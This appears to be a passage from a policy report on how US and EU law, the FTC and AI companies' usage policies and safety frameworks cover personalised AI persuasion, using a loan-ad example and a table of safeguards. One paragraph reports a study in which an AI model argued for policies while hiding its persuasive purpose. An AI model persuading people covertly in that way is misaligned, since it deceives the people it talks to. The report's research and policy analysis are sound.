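American rules on political AI mostly cover deceptive content. Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 banning harmful or deceptive AI content in elections or requiring a label on it. Nearly all the labelling laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake video of a candidate, and most apply only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that no court has yet settled which uses of AI these laws cover. A federal bill from October 2026 would require labels on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, but not on text conversations.

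The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in commercial messages. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, by statement or omission, about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A chatbot that hid a paid recommendation would probably be deceptive. The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica did not settle whether personalised political ads are acceptable.

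This leaves a gap for messages that are true, personalised and unlabelled. Suppose a campaign infers from a broker's data that a voter cares for a parent with dementia, and sends her an accurate message about its candidate's plan for home care. No federal rule requires the campaign to tell her that an AI wrote the message or that the campaign knows about her parent. The state laws on deceptive content don't apply because nothing in the message is false. The philosophers disagreed about whether she should mind, but American law mostly gives her no way to find out how the message was written or why she received it.

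### What the companies' own rules cover

AI companies forbid some uses that the law allows. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans using its services for political campaigning or to exploit people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025 to allow more political writing, but kept its bans on deceptive election content and on targeting voters. Google's generative AI policy covers fewer political uses, mainly misleading claims about elections and government.

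The companies also publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, and its researchers have since measured it in the experiments on investments and supplements. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for manipulation in 2025. European law now requires companies with the most advanced models, including these three, to address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

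There is little public evidence about how well the usage rules work. The models themselves do little to prevent misuse. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an OpenAI model argued for 60 policies while following instructions to hide its purpose. This was legitimate research with consenting adults, but a real campaign could give the same instructions. A company that bans campaigning therefore has to detect it from how customers use the model, and a campaign that loses its account can switch to an open model that runs on its own computers.

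Promises about advertising are easier to check because users can see the ads. According to Qiu and Mei, Anthropic has promised that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers and that Claude will not include unrequested product placements. If a company broke such a promise, the FTC could treat the breach as deception, so publishing a voluntary policy can make it partly enforceable.

### An accurate loan ad for someone short of money

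An example shows how these safeguards interact. A woman tells a chatbot that she is behind on her rent. The system infers that she is in financial trouble and shows her an ad from a licensed lender, written for her. The ad offers €500 today, in time to pay her landlord, and correctly states that she would repay €600 in three months.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Does it apply to this ad? |
|---|---|---|
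| EU label for AI | Talking to an AI | Yes, but it does not reveal the inference about her money |
| "Sponsored" label | Payment for the ad | Yes, but it does not explain why she got this ad |
| Notice of the AI's instructions | No general legal duty | Only if the company chooses to give one |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Manipulation or deception, and significant harm | Probably not, if the ad is clear |
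| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Use of her economic situation, and significant harm | Depends on what the loan does to her |
| EU consumer law | Misleading or aggressive selling | Possibly, if the presentation misleads |
| EU data protection law | Use of her personal data | Yes, and she can object to its use for marketing |
| EU political advertising rules | Political ads | No |
| US state laws on election AI | Deceptive election content | No |
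| US Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair practices | Probably not, if she can understand the terms and refuse |
| Company policies | Varies | Claude has no ads; elsewhere it depends on which lenders the company accepts |

The ban on exploiting vulnerability comes closest to covering this problem. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes and desperate circumstances. Such an ad could break the law even if every word in it were true. Consumer law can also apply to true statements, because the EU's highest court has held that accurate information may mislead people because of how a company presents it.

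But the woman's loan may not be predatory. If it saves her from eviction for €100 in interest, the ad has helped her. If she cannot repay and has to borrow again every three months, after a year she will have paid €400 in interest and still owe the original €500. The message and the inference are the same in both cases, so an authority has to look at what happens to borrowers. It would also need evidence that the ad changed what they did, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

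The woman's protection against a political ad would depend on where she lives. Suppose the same inference leads an advertiser to show her an accurate ad about a candidate who wants to freeze rents. In the EU, the advertiser would need her explicit consent to use her data for political ads. It would also have to show that it had collected the data from her, which could be hard when the data is a guess about her finances. Neither ban in the AI Act would be likely to help her, since it would be very hard to show that supporting the candidate had harmed her. In the United States, the ad would be one of the true, personalised and unlabelled messages that the law doesn't cover.

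### The useful tailoring that strict rules would block

Strict rules against personalised persuasion would also stop messages that help people. A chatbot with information about why someone smokes can give them better reasons to stop than a leaflet can. Under the Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that steers people towards quitting falls outside the ban, even if it uses subliminal techniques and causes some temporary discomfort, because it is unlikely to do significant harm.

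Warnings can also undermine persuasion that helps people. After their first study, Carrella and colleagues removed government recommendations such as COVID-19 measures from their set of ads, because a warning pop-up might have made people doubt sound medical advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions made people think worse of the campaign's methods and support stronger penalties against it. A health service that disclosed its attempts to persuade people might face the same reaction.

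Whether a warning on all persuasion by chatbots does more good than harm depends on how much of that persuasion is harmful. Suppose that, of every 100 attempts to persuade someone, 95 would each do one unit of good and 5 would each do one unit of harm. A warning that halved the effect of every attempt would remove 47.5 units of benefit to prevent 2.5 units of harm. It makes more sense to require a notice only when somebody has instructed the chatbot to promote a product, candidate or cause. Most health advice would then carry no notice, but a clinic's chatbot would need one if it had been told to promote the clinic's own treatments.

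Rules that depend on harm, such as Article 5, don't restrict most useful tailoring, but they also don't restrict most political messages or messages that cause only small losses. Rules that depend on data are easier to enforce but restrict more harmless messages. Critics of the EU's political advertising rules worry about their effect on charities that campaign on subjects such as abortion and domestic violence, and Meta's withdrawal removed paid issue ads whether or not they were tailored.

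Requiring consent is a reasonable compromise for health messages. EU data protection law generally requires a company to get explicit consent before it uses someone's health information to personalise advertising, so a person with diabetes can agree to receive tailored reminders without letting a supplement company use the same information. The main drawback is that some of the people who would benefit most from tailored messages will never see the request or will refuse it.
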